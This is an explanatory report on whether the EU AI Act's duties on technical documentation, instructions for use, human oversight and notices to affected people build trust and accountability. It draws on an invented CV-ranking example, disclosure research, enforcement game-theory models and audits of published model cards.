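# Whether AI documentation, instructions and human oversight rules produce trust and accountability

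## What the laws require and what they promise

Lawmakers increasingly require companies that make or use artificial intelligence (AI) to document their systems, write instructions for buyers, appoint people to monitor the output and notify the people a decision affects. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) contains the most detailed set of these duties. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it two years later. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, meaning AI in uses that the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or rights, such as hiring, credit and medical devices. A narrower US rule on health-record software rests on similar reasoning. The officials behind these laws expect them to make AI transparent, accountable and worthy of trust. Much of that depends on whether the information enables the people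 who receive it to act on an AI output.

A recruiter, for example, uses a program to rank 200 job applications. In the Act's terms, the company that sells the program under its own name is the provider, and her employer, which uses it in its work, is the deployer. The provider has supplied instructions for use that explain what the program is for, how accurate it is, when it performs worse, and how to supervise it. The program ranks a woman with a long gap in her work history at number 130. From the instructions, the recruiter can learn that the program makes mistakes and roughly how many. Can she also learn whether this ranking is a mistake, and what can she do if she suspects it is?

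### The stated aims

Article 1 of the Act gives its purpose as improving the EU's internal market and promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission is blunter on its policy page, *AI Act*: "The AI Act ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer." In an example close to the recruiter's case, the Commission writes that it is often impossible to find out why a system reached a decision, so it can be hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged in hiring or in a claim for public benefits.

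The recitals of the EU AI Act, the numbered paragraphs before its articles, explain the law's purposes but create no duties. The legislators cite "the need to build trust" in Recital 6. They recall seven principles in Recital 27, including human oversight, transparency and accountability, which a Commission-appointed expert group wrote in 2019 to help make AI trustworthy. In Recital 66, they describe the requirements for high-risk systems, including documentation and oversight, as "necessary to effectively mitigate the risks".

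Pieced together, the argument is that companies carry out the duties, the duties lower the risks, the systems come to deserve trust, people then trust them, and trust increases uptake. Any of these steps could fail even if the others hold. The recitals on the individual duties are also more modest than the Commission's page, and Recitals 72 and 73 don't address how the public will feel. According to Recital 72, transparency should address the opacity of some systems and help deployers meet their obligations and make informed decisions. Under Recital 73, oversight should ensure that people use systems as intended and deal with their effects.

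### What providers owe

The duties begin with a file that the recruiter will probably never see. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 11*, a provider must draw up technical documentation before it puts a high-risk system on the market, and must keep it current. Its readers are national authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that member states designate to assess products. The contents, which the Commission's text of *Annex IV* sets out, include:

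- the main design choices, with their rationale and any trade-offs;
- the origin and labelling of the training data;
- signed and dated test reports;
- accuracy for particular groups of people;
- an account of why the chosen performance metrics suit the system.

Smaller firms may use a simplified form. A notified body does not normally read the file for a hiring program before the sale. Hiring is one of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, but among those uses, outside assessment currently concerns only biometric systems, according to the European Union's amending regulation. The vendor of a CV-ranking tool therefore assesses its own product, and authorities see the file only if they ask for it.

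Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that providers and deployers can spot risks and monitor the system in use. It sets minimum contents for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, including the time of each use, the database searched and the identity of the people who verified a match, but it sets none for hiring software. A hiring software vendor could arguably comply without recording how often recruiters depart from the ranking, although that is one of the first figures to check when judging whether oversight works.

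The recruiter's own document falls under Article 13. Its opening paragraph requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must be concise, complete, correct and clear, and comprehensible to deployers. (Concise and complete pull against each other, and the choice between them falls to the provider.) They must contain at least:

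- the provider's identity and contact details;
- the system's intended purpose;
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that deployers can expect, with the accuracy metrics, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them;
- known or foreseeable circumstances, in proper use or predictable misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where applicable, any technical features that help to explain an output, and information for interpreting it;
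- when appropriate, performance for the specific people or groups on whom deployers will use the system;
- when appropriate, specifications for input data and relevant facts about the training and test data;
- any later changes that the provider settled in advance, at the first conformity assessment;
- the human oversight measures;
- computing needs, expected lifetime and maintenance;
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

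The "when appropriate" items matter more to the recruiter than their wording suggests. In an invented example, 40 of the 200 applicants are suited to the job, the program puts 40 people forward, and, according to the instructions, it misses one suited applicant in ten. She can work out that about four suited people are among the 160 it leaves out, but not which four. Reading all 160 files at five minutes each would take more than thirteen hours, and her employer bought the program to avoid that work.

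The instructions could also state that the program misses three in ten suited applicants who have a career gap of over a year. If ten of the 40 suited applicants have such a gap, they account for three of the four misses. Perhaps 20 files below the line show a gap, including number 130, and she can read those in under two hours. With only the overall figure, she would know how much to worry but not which files to open.

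Providers have to judge when such a figure is "appropriate", and the same wording applies to a radiology tool and a credit score. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), an issue paper on the open questions in Article 13, treats this range of techniques and uses as a central challenge in implementing the Act.

The overall accuracy figure is useful too, though probably earlier, to the person choosing a system. The legislators also expected the instructions to help deployers make that choice. A personnel director can compare three products by their accuracy figures, but a recruiter who receives the chosen product's ranking months later can do much less with its figure alone.

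Article 14 covers human oversight, the assignment of people to monitor a system, interpret its output and override or stop it. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They can build safeguards into the product or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Either way, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

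- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

All five items are abilities. The article does not set a standard for how many bad outputs an overseer should catch, or require anyone to count them. The second item is an odd duty to place on a provider, since awareness is a state of the user's mind and the provider could plausibly claim to have enabled it with a paragraph of warning. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how hard this requirement would be to enforce and argue that the focus on providers does not adequately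 address design and context as causes of the bias. Context would include the recruiter's workload, which the provider does not control.

Article 14 prescribes a procedure only for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it, unless this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law in policing, migration, border control or asylum.

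### What deployers owe, and to whom

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* sets out the employer's duties as a deployer. Deployers must use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Where they control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use and report the problem if they have reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the Act. On paper this is the strongest provision for the recruiter, because she needs authority and support to spend two hours on files that the program has ranked low. But the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and it sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload.

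| What | Who owes it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Provider | National authorities and notified bodies |
| Logs | Provider builds the function; deployer keeps the records | Provider and deployer, for monitoring |
| Instructions for use | Provider | Deployer |
| Means of oversight | Provider | The deployer's overseers |
| Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Deployer | No named recipient |
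| Reports of risks and serious incidents | Deployer | Provider, distributor or importer, market surveillance authority |
| Notice that a system is in use at work | Employer | Workers and their representatives |
| Notice that a system is in use in a decision | Deployer | The person concerned |

The woman at number 130 receives almost nothing beyond what is in the last row. She is an "affected person", the literature's term for someone about whom a decision is made with the help of an AI system. Article 26 requires the employer to inform her only that she is "subject to the use of the high-risk AI system", though Recital 93 adds that the notice should cover the system's purpose and the type of decision. The employer keeps the accuracy figure, the warning about career gaps and the overseer's name, except for anything she may obtain through a separate right to an explanation of certain decisions.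 She could perhaps find the instructions in a public EU database, where Annex VIII requires providers of most Annex III systems to file them, but she would need the product's name, which Article 26 does not require the employer to give her.

### Design before information

Information is also the last resort in the Act's own scheme. Article 9 requires providers to run a risk management system, in which they continuously find, estimate and treat risks until they can judge the remaining risk acceptable. They must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. Mitigation and control measures come second, and information for deployers, with training where appropriate, comes third. The article does not use the word "priority", but it explicitly applies the second step to risks that the first cannot eliminate. Article 14 gives human oversight a similar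 role, particularly for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements.

If the hiring program's vendor knows that the ranking penalises career gaps and can feasibly retrain the model to stop it, mentioning the problem in the instructions is no substitute for retraining. The order of the steps still leaves the vendor some discretion, because the vendor makes the first judgement of what is feasible. For the third step, Article 9 requires providers to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of the deployer, and the setting in which people will use the system.

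### What the words mean

The most useful definition of transparency for testing these laws is the availability of information about a system, whether or not anyone understands or uses it. Article 13 requires more, because deployers must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. Whether a hiring system complies therefore depends partly on the recruiters who use it. Article 9 requires providers to test whether a system meets all the high-risk requirements. Read strictly, this would include trying the instructions out on some recruiters, although neither article explicitly requires such a trial.

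Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system or institution, and researchers measure it by what people say. Trustworthiness is whether the system or institution deserves that trust. Reliance is whether a person follows the system's output. A recruiter who says a hiring program is bad but always interviews its top ten candidates has low trust and high reliance. Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct outputs and reject wrong ones. Overreliance is following wrong outputs.

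The Commission's sentence about Europeans is a claim about trust, while Article 1 concerns trustworthiness, and a product can have either without the other. Extensive documentation might reassure people about a poor product. A frank account of a good product's faults might make a recruiter trust it less but use it better, which would benefit the woman at number 130.

A widely used definition of accountability comes from a 2007 article by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. He describes a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The actor owes the forum an account of its conduct, the forum can ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing a document provides at most part of that account. A market surveillance authority can be a forum for the vendor, since it can demand the technical file and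 act on what it finds. The employer is a weaker forum, which can complain, report or cancel the contract. The notice to the rejected applicant does not by itself give her the power to question anyone.

### The position in December 2026

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The EU says it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed an August 2025 deadline, and the European Commission describes their standards as voluntary "but decisive for legal certainty".

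The amendment also softened the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which covers staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate. They must now "take measures to support" literacy, but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Legislators argued that strict obligations did not suit every firm and weighed most on small ones. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that the stricter Article 26 rule on the competence and training of overseers survives. That rule, too, will not apply until December 2027, so for now the recruiter's employer must give her some support in learning about AI but need not ensure any particular result.

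Some systems may remain exempt for much longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the requirements will apply to an Annex III system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date, and systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. The exemption covers the type and model, so a vendor that sells its first copy in November 2027 may keep selling the same design to private employers without ever writing Article 13 instructions. Regulators have not yet had to decide how many updates a ranking program can receive before its design has changed significantly.

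These duties have no compliance record yet. No provider has had to hand over instructions under Article 13, and no authority has had to decide whether a recruiter could use them. Evidence on whether such duties work therefore has to come from documents companies already publish voluntarily, older disclosure laws and experiments.

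## Why disclosure could build trust and accountability, and why it could fail

There is no compliance record to examine, so the case for the AI Act's duties rests on an argument about how people behave when they receive information or expect someone else to read it. Parts of that argument hold even if the recruiter never reads her instructions.

### The case for disclosure

The vendor of the hiring program knows more about its faults than any customer does. Suppose the law required the vendor to publish the figure from the earlier invented example, that the program misses three in ten suitable applicants with a long career gap. A personnel director could then buy a rival product with a lower figure, and a recruiter whose employer already owns the program could go back and read the files of applicants with long gaps. Vendors of poor products would lose sales and so have a reason to improve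 them.

Authorities and courts can use the same paperwork as evidence. If the woman at number 130 complains, officials can demand the vendor's technical file, find a signed and dated test report, and ask why the vendor sold a program with a fault it had already measured. Without the file, they would have to piece together what the vendor knew from emails and memories. Accountability in Bovens's sense needs a forum that can ask questions, and documentation gives officials and courts specific facts to ask about.

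Disclosure may also work before anyone reads what is disclosed. Engineers who know that an authority could ask for the test report may fix the career-gap problem so that they never have to record it. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) points to US chemical companies that began cutting toxic pollution before the public and press had responded to their figures. Having to write a figure down can also draw attention to it. According to *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), some chief executives who had to sign their companies' pollution reports said that this made them focus on the total for the first time.

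The last step in the argument is that if products improve and inspectors catch the ones that don't, people have good reason to depend on AI, and they may come to do so without reading any documentation. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) defends the Act partly on these grounds and cites aviation as a precedent. It puts the risk of a fatal crash at 1 in 25,000 per flight in the US and Canada in 1959, and at about 1 in 29 million in the US and EU now. But the paper credits a central safety authority and systematic safety assessments of aircraft, and passengers comparing crash statistics probably contributed little, so this is better evidence for regulation in general than for disclosure.

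### The action cycle

Fung and colleagues studied eighteen "targeted transparency" policies, in which a government compels organisations to publish specific facts to reduce a specific risk. They argue that such a policy works only if every step of an "action cycle" happens. The vendor publishes a fact, and users notice it, understand it and change what they do. The vendor then notices the change, works out the reason and alters the product.

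They count a policy as effective only if the vendor's response advances the law's purpose, because people can also respond in ways that work against it. A recruiter who learns that the program's scores are unreliable for people with career gaps might skip those people altogether, which would leave the woman at number 130 worse off.

On this account, users act on information when it helps with a goal they already have, reaches them when and where they make the decision, and is easy to understand. Los Angeles County's restaurant grades meet all of these conditions. Since 1998, restaurants there have had to post a grade from A to C in the window, based on their latest hygiene inspection, so passers-by can read it before deciding whether to go in. US rules on hazardous chemicals at work meet few of the conditions. Employers must provide data sheets, but these are highly technical, and job seekers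 normally cannot see them before accepting a job. Even workers who understand the sheets may find it daunting to change jobs or persuade managers to buy a different chemical.

For the cycle to work, the vendor must also care about the users' response, receive it in a usable form and interpret it correctly. Fung and colleagues imagine a cereal maker that blames falling sales on a rival's advertising when shoppers are reacting to the sugar content on the label. A software vendor could as easily misread why it lost a contract.

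They rated eight of the policies in depth and found restaurant grades, company financial reports and data on mortgage lending highly effective. The mortgage data is the most instructive for AI because few borrowers looked at it, but community groups and bank regulators did. A bank that wanted to merge had to satisfy those regulators about its lending. At the other end is the US rule that large employers must give sixty days' notice of plant closures. The notice is easy to read, but the company has already made its decision by the time it goes out. The Act's notice to the woman at number 130 is more like the closure notice than a restaurant grade, since she can read it in seconds but do very little with it.

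Weil and colleagues, who support disclosure, advise governments to look for other tools when no agreed measure exists, when nobody can communicate the risk clearly, or when the agency in charge lacks capacity. Hiring software probably lacks an agreed measure. A vendor could define a suitable applicant as one whom past recruiters would have hired, and a program that copied those recruiters' dislike of career gaps would then score very well.

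### From opening a document to acting on it

The cycle can break at any step, and modest losses at each step add up. In the invented example below, 1,000 recruiters receive the instructions for the same program. Each percentage in the second column applies only to the people who got through the previous step.

| Step | Share who get through | Recruiters left | Share able to act if everyone got through this step |
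|---|---|---|---|
| Open the document | 50% | 500 | 24% |
| Understand it | 60% | 300 | 20% |
| See what to do | 50% | 150 | 24% |
| Have the authority to do it | 80% | 120 | 15% |

Only 120 of the 1,000, or 12%, can act on what the vendor disclosed, although at least half of those who reach each step get through it. Rewriting the instructions so that every reader understood them would raise the share who can act to only 20%. The last column is a little optimistic, since recruiters whose employer makes them open the document will probably understand it less well than those who choose to.

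Now suppose one expert reads on behalf of everyone, such as a buyer for a large group of employers or an official at a market surveillance authority, and has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of the four steps. The expert then has about a 66% chance of completing all four. If the expert rejects the product or makes the vendor retrain it, all 1,000 recruiters benefit, including the 880 who could not have acted themselves. But because everyone depends on the same reader, there is about a one-in-three chance that nobody benefits. A second, independent expert would cut that to about 12%, although two experts who rely on the same test report from the vendor are not independent.

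An expert reader also cannot tell the recruiter whether number 130 is a mistake. The expert can find out that the program treats career gaps badly, but someone with the file has to check the individual case.

### Objections and replies

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, would say the example is too favorable to disclosure. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that mandated disclosure fails so regularly that lawmakers should stop relying on it, and that redesigning the forms will not fix it. People dislike making unfamiliar decisions and often skip the paperwork for sensible reasons. A long notice overwhelms them, and even a short one competes with all the others they receive. Lawmakers keep choosing disclosure partly because it looks cheap and provokes little opposition. In the example, if only 1% of recruiters opened the instructions and the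 other shares stayed the same, about two in a thousand could act.

Much of this evidence concerns consumers and patients, who may see a given form only once, so it may not apply to a recruiter who uses the program every week and whose employer has a legal duty to follow the instructions. The chemicals case offers some support for this distinction, since Fung and colleagues conclude that the data sheets helped communication between manufacturers and their business customers more than they helped workers. That is encouraging for the personnel director, who resembles the business customer, but less so for the recruiter, who is closer to the worker.

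Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and society, argue in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that even a person who reads and understands everything may have no power over what she sees. They list ten limits of transparency, including that it can be disconnected from power, that it favours seeing over understanding, and that an organisation can easily hide what matters under a mass of material. They also argue that an algorithmic system consists of people and institutions as well as code, so inspecting the code misses much of it. Full access to the model would not give the recruiter time to open file 130 if her manager expects ten interviews booked by noon.

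Defenders of the Act can answer that it combines information with powers. Overseers must be able to override the output, and employers must give them authority and support. The objection then applies to disclosure on its own, but it remains an open question whether overseers can use these powers in practice. Eguiluz and colleagues, who support the Act, accept that an overseer without adequate training, competence or authority could be worse than none, because their presence gives the system false legitimacy. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, makes a similar criticism of oversight policies.

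The philosopher Onora O'Neill questions whether more trust is the right goal. In *A Question of Trust* (2002), her Reith Lectures for the BBC, she argues that people should want to trust those who deserve it, and that more trust is no achievement if it goes to the untrustworthy. She also doubts that openness reliably helps, because it removes secrecy but not deception. It can release a flood of unsorted material that leaves the public more suspicious, and people who know that their words will become public may trim them. For example, a vendor's lawyers might change "misses three in ten suitable applicants with a career gap" to "performance may vary for non-standard career histories", which is true but too vague to be useful.

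Part of the reply is that the Act's first article aims at trustworthy AI, whatever the Commission's web page promises. The signed test reports the Act requires also give an authority something to compare with a vague sentence in the instructions. Fung and colleagues found plenty of evasion, including companies that lowered their reported pollution by changing how they estimated it, and they recommend continually revising the measures. A vendor inclined to evade would be unlikely to behave better if it could stay silent. But none of this helps a reader who has only the vague sentence, and O'Neill seems right that anyone without access to the file needs information they can assess.

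Even if the aim is trustworthiness, someone has to decide what it means. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the EU treats AI as trustworthy when its risks are acceptable, and that this rests on a "simplistic" idea of trust. Somebody sets the threshold for acceptable risk, and a system either meets it or doesn't, whereas trustworthiness comes in degrees and depends on who is doing the trusting. The vendor might judge its program's overall miss rate of one in ten acceptable and lawfully sell the program, while the woman at number 130, for whom the rate is three in ten, has good reason not to trust it.

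In a working paper version, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022) also call the prospects of engineering citizens' trust uncertain and warn that people may trust systems more or less than the systems deserve. The link from trust to uptake looks weak too. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023), a summary of their critique, describes the Act as based on the assumption that people would not be comfortable paying for a public service that uses AI they distrust. But a recruiter uses the program because her employer bought it, and the applicant has no say in whether it is used. Solaiman (2025), in *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust*, reports the related criticism that a law centred on risk neglects relationships, which matter particularly in healthcare.

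A defender could reply that officials can test AI for risk but cannot make people trust it by law. Calvin Ho and Karel Caals, in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* (2024), read the Act as an attempt to create an "epistemic environment of trust". This could mean that the law need not make anyone trust AI, only ensure that people who do trust it have grounds for doing so. For most people, those grounds will be that someone competent has checked it, so it matters a great deal whether the checkers have any reason to do their job.

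### Whether regulators have reason to enforce

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) examines this with a mathematical model of three groups of players: users, developers (the Act's providers) and regulators, who may be public bodies or private auditors working for a government. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy more successful members of their own group, so it doesn't have to assume that anyone is fully rational or fully informed.

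| Player | Choice | Advantage of the first option over the second |
|---|---|---|
| User | Adopt the AI or refuse it | b[y + e(1 − y)] |
| Developer | Follow the safety rules or ignore them | uxz − c |
| Regulator | Enforce the rules or do nothing | −k − vx(1 − y) |

Here x is the share of users who adopt AI, y the share of developers who follow the rules and z the share of regulators who enforce them. A user gains b from safe AI and e times b from unsafe AI, where e is less than 1 and is negative if the AI does harm. Safety costs the developer c, and an unsafe developer loses u if a regulator catches it. Enforcement costs the regulator k, plus v for each developer it punishes. If unsafe AI harms users as much as safe AI helps them (e = −1), users gain from adopting only when more than half of developers follow the rules.

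Regulators receive funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not they enforce the rules, so enforcement only adds costs and dies out. With no enforcement (z = 0), the developer's advantage from safety falls to −c, and developers stop making their AI safe. Users then adopt AI only if unsafe AI still leaves them better off than no AI. Raising the fine has no effect, because the model multiplies it by z.

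Alalawi and colleagues try two remedies. One is for the government to reward regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. This works only partly, because regulators earn less as fewer developers are unsafe. In one example, enforcement costs 0.5 and the reward is worth 1.5 after the cost of punishing, so once every user adopts AI, enforcement is worthwhile only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. As developers improve, regulators enforce less and unsafe products return. When unsafe AI does users real harm, the reward often fails to start this cycle because nobody adopts AI.

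The other remedy is for users to adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation, so that funding reaches only the regulators who enforce. With funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, regulators gain by enforcing once about one user in seven follows this rule, even without a reward. If enforcement costs 5, more than the funding, the remedy fails. In this model, users can count on a safe product only when regulators gain by enforcing.

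Users would therefore need to know whether anybody checks the vendor, and the instructions for use need not include that. The model assumes that regulators' reputations are public before users decide. In practice someone would have to make them public, and Alalawi and colleagues suggest registers of models and regulators that publish their planned tests in advance.

The funding assumption is less secure. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), in which language models play the same game, justifies it by supposing that taxes on AI sales fund regulators, or that governments spend more on regulation as uptake grows. But a regulator on a fixed budget gets no extra funding when another employer buys hiring software. The game also leaves out users' choice between rival products and the race between developers. Because it isn't based on data, it can show what follows from its assumptions but not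 how regulators behave.

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), a team that overlaps with the first one, model checking by users instead. Their paper, *Trust or Check?*, defines trust as checking less often and treats the penalty for unsafe AI as fixed. In the model, AI becomes safe and widely used when the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety and the cost of checking is low enough for users to check at least occasionally. A low cost of checking can partly make up for a weak penalty. In one simulation, the penalty was a fifth of the cost of safety, and developers still turned to safe products when checking cost little. At a higher cost of checking, safety repeatedly rose and collapsed because users stopped checking once products were good.

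The payoffs in that simulation also make the 12% more encouraging. A developer earns 3.5 per round from safe AI. Unsafe AI earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but averages only 0.39 per round over ten rounds from one who checks and leaves after the first. If 12% of users check and the rest never do, unsafe AI earns about 3.48 per round, slightly less than safe AI. If only 10% check, it earns more. These figures are illustrative and the margin is thin, but they show how a small minority of readers could protect everyone else, provided they can recognise a fault and are free to leave. The recruiter may well be unable to do either.

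### What would count against each theory

| Theory | Prediction | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure works by anticipation | Providers fix faults before they publish, especially where they expect an inspection | Providers publish the documents and leave their systems as they were |
| Fung and colleagues | Disclosure changes conduct when facts are useful, timely and clear and users have a choice | Notices that meet all these conditions change nothing |
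| Ben-Shahar and Schneider | People ignore or misuse even well-designed notices | A redesigned notice keeps improving decisions in ordinary use |
| Ananny and Crawford | People who understand a fault still cannot correct it without power | Information alone improves outcomes as much as extra time and authority do |
| O'Neill | Publication duties produce evasive documents that do not help readers to place trust well | Providers report faults frankly, and readers trust good systems more and bad ones less |
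| Laux and colleagues | Public trust does not reliably follow legal compliance | Trust rises when systems comply and falls when they do not |
| Alalawi and colleagues | Developers comply only where regulators enforce, and regulators enforce only where they gain by it | Developers comply just as well under regulators who never inspect |

O'Neill's main claim, that lawmakers should aim at trustworthiness, is about which goal is worth pursuing, so no finding could refute it. The most direct disagreement is between Ben-Shahar and Schneider on one side and Fung and colleagues on the other. If the vendor puts a one-line warning beside the score of every applicant with a career gap, and the recruiter has time to open those files, Fung and colleagues' conditions for a working action cycle suggest that she will open many of them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would probably expect her to stop noticing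 the warning within weeks.

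## What published AI documentation contains

To find out what companies disclose, researchers have read the documents that AI developers already publish and recorded what they contain. These documents are an imperfect guide to what the AI Act will produce, because for most of them no authority could punish a company for leaving a section blank.

### Model cards and datasheets

Most of these documents are model cards. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then mostly at Google, proposed that developers publish a short structured document with every trained model. Timnit Gebru and colleagues had proposed a similar document for datasets in *Datasheets for Datasets*, which first circulated in 2018 and took its name from the sheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet records a dataset's purpose, contents, collection and cleaning methods, suitable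 uses, and maintainer.

A complete model card has nine sections. For the invented hiring program, they might read as follows.

| Section | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | Vendor, version, date, licence, contact address |
| Intended use | Ranking applications for office jobs; unsuitable for promotions or dismissals |
| Factors | Career gaps, age, sex and the language of the CV may affect accuracy |
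| Metrics | Share of suitable applicants missed, and the reason for choosing this measure |
| Evaluation data | 5,000 past applications to three employers |
| Training data | Applications and hiring decisions from earlier years |
| Quantitative analyses | Misses one suitable applicant in ten overall, but three in ten with a gap of over a year |
| Ethical considerations | Past recruiters may have disliked career gaps |
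| Caveats and recommendations | Read the files of low-ranked applicants with long gaps |

The recruiter needs the row on quantitative analyses, which is also central to Mitchell and colleagues' proposal because they particularly wanted results broken down by group.

Model cards spread through Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and each model's card is its front page. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted more than 2.6 million public models there in February 2026. The cards' readers are usually other developers. A hiring-software vendor, for example, might build its program on a shared model, read that model's card, and later write instructions for the recruiter. If the card leaves out how the model performs for particular groups, the vendor must run its own tests or leave the recruiter without that information.

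### What developers fill in

In the largest audit, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 Hugging Face model cards, though the audit predates most of the models now in use. They found that developers filled in the training section most consistently and neglected environmental impact, limitations and evaluation most often. Most models with substantial downloads had a card, but the cards varied widely in how informative they were.

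A later count of 100 cards, in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), looks more encouraging. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, computing needs and evaluation metrics. Roughly 60% listed uses for which the model is unsuitable, and only about 20% covered interpretability, or how people can make sense of what the model does. The two audits seem to disagree about evaluation, probably in part because Liang and colleagues included thousands of obscure models and because a developer can name a metric without describing a proper test.

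*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with 43 requirements, drawn mainly from 26 ethics guidelines and three documentation frameworks. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five were chosen at random from models then trending on Hugging Face. All ten explained the quality of the data, the training process or the results. Four of the praised cards and two of the trending ones assessed the risks of using the model. Four of the praised cards and none of the trending ones advised users on reducing the risks.

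Ten cards are too few for a reliable percentage. But the study also found hardly any explanation of what makes a model more or less accurate, even though Mitchell and colleagues had given that subject its own section, where the career-gap problem would belong.

Nearly all popular models now have a model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found cards for 498. It found safety-related material for 376 models and a reference to an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, for 106. Only 183 models had any keyword on harmful bias or the related risk of uniform outputs. The search for safety material was generous because it relied on keywords from a US government list of AI risks, so a statement that a model "may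 generate harmful content" could be enough. Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections are this vague and don't explain how anyone tested the model or when it failed. This vagueness is close to the evasive wording that O'Neill expected, although the audit doesn't show whether developers were hiding test results or had none.

Chae and colleagues argue that even a good card is not enough, because it informs people without binding them. They want developers to add standard use policies and licences that can enforce them, since the usual open-source licences let people use a model for almost anything. For high-risk systems in the EU, Article 26 will partly address this by requiring deployers to follow the provider's instructions, but it will not bind the employer to a card that another company wrote for a model inside the product. Chae and colleagues also want cards to record which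 other models shaped a model's training. Without that record, a vendor who finds a bias may struggle to trace its source.

Market pressure could in principle improve the cards. Among 66,909 established models on the site, Wu and colleagues found that the most popular tenth had longer cards, more code examples, and more links to research papers and to code on GitHub than the bottom 80%. Chae and colleagues, however, found essentially no relation between a model's downloads and the number of safety and governance terms in its card (downloads explained less than 1% of the variation).

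Both findings can be true. Chae and colleagues looked only within the top 500, where every model is popular, and they counted different things from the other study. A developer who wants users has a strong reason to include example code, because it helps them get the model running. A paragraph about the people the model works badly for may put users off. The users who reward good cards are also mostly engineers, who aren't harmed when an application is wrongly rejected.

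### One card and three questions

Suppose the recruiter's employer wants to transcribe job interviews automatically and is considering Whisper medium, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI. The model's card is one of the ten that Puhlfürß and colleagues read, and one of the five that earlier studies had praised. The employer checks the card for answers to three questions.

OpenAI's model card for Whisper, its speech recognition model, gives the amount of training audio (680,000 hours) and how it divides between English and 98 other languages. OpenAI warns that the model is less accurate in languages with little training data, and that errors may be more common for some accents, sexes, races and ages. The card does not give the size of any of these differences, so an employer that interviews many people with strong regional accents can't tell from it whether the problem would be trivial or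 serious enough to rule out using the model.

**What error rate should I expect?** The card reports that the model gets about 2.9% of words wrong on recordings of people reading audiobooks aloud. At that rate, a transcript of a 4,500-word interview would contain about 130 errors, and there will probably be more if the applicant is nervous or the phone line is poor. OpenAI refers readers to a research paper for full results and urges them to test the model in their own setting before deploying it. That is good advice, but it leaves the employer to find the error rate for its own interviews.

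In the model card, OpenAI recommends against using the model in high-risk areas such as decision-making, and warns that the transcript may include words nobody spoke. Hiring is decision-making, so the employer should use a different tool. The open-source licence would still allow the employer to use the model.

The employer can act on the last answer because it rules out a use. The warnings about accents and age are true and honest, but they help the employer little because nearly any speech model has some such weakness. A table of error rates by accent would have let the employer compare this model with a rival.

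### What the largest developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates the transparency of companies that develop the large general-purpose models on which others build products. Its third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), appeared in December 2025 and scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover how the model is made, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. Two team members scored each company separately on each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled disagreements by discussion, and each company then received its scores and could contest them.

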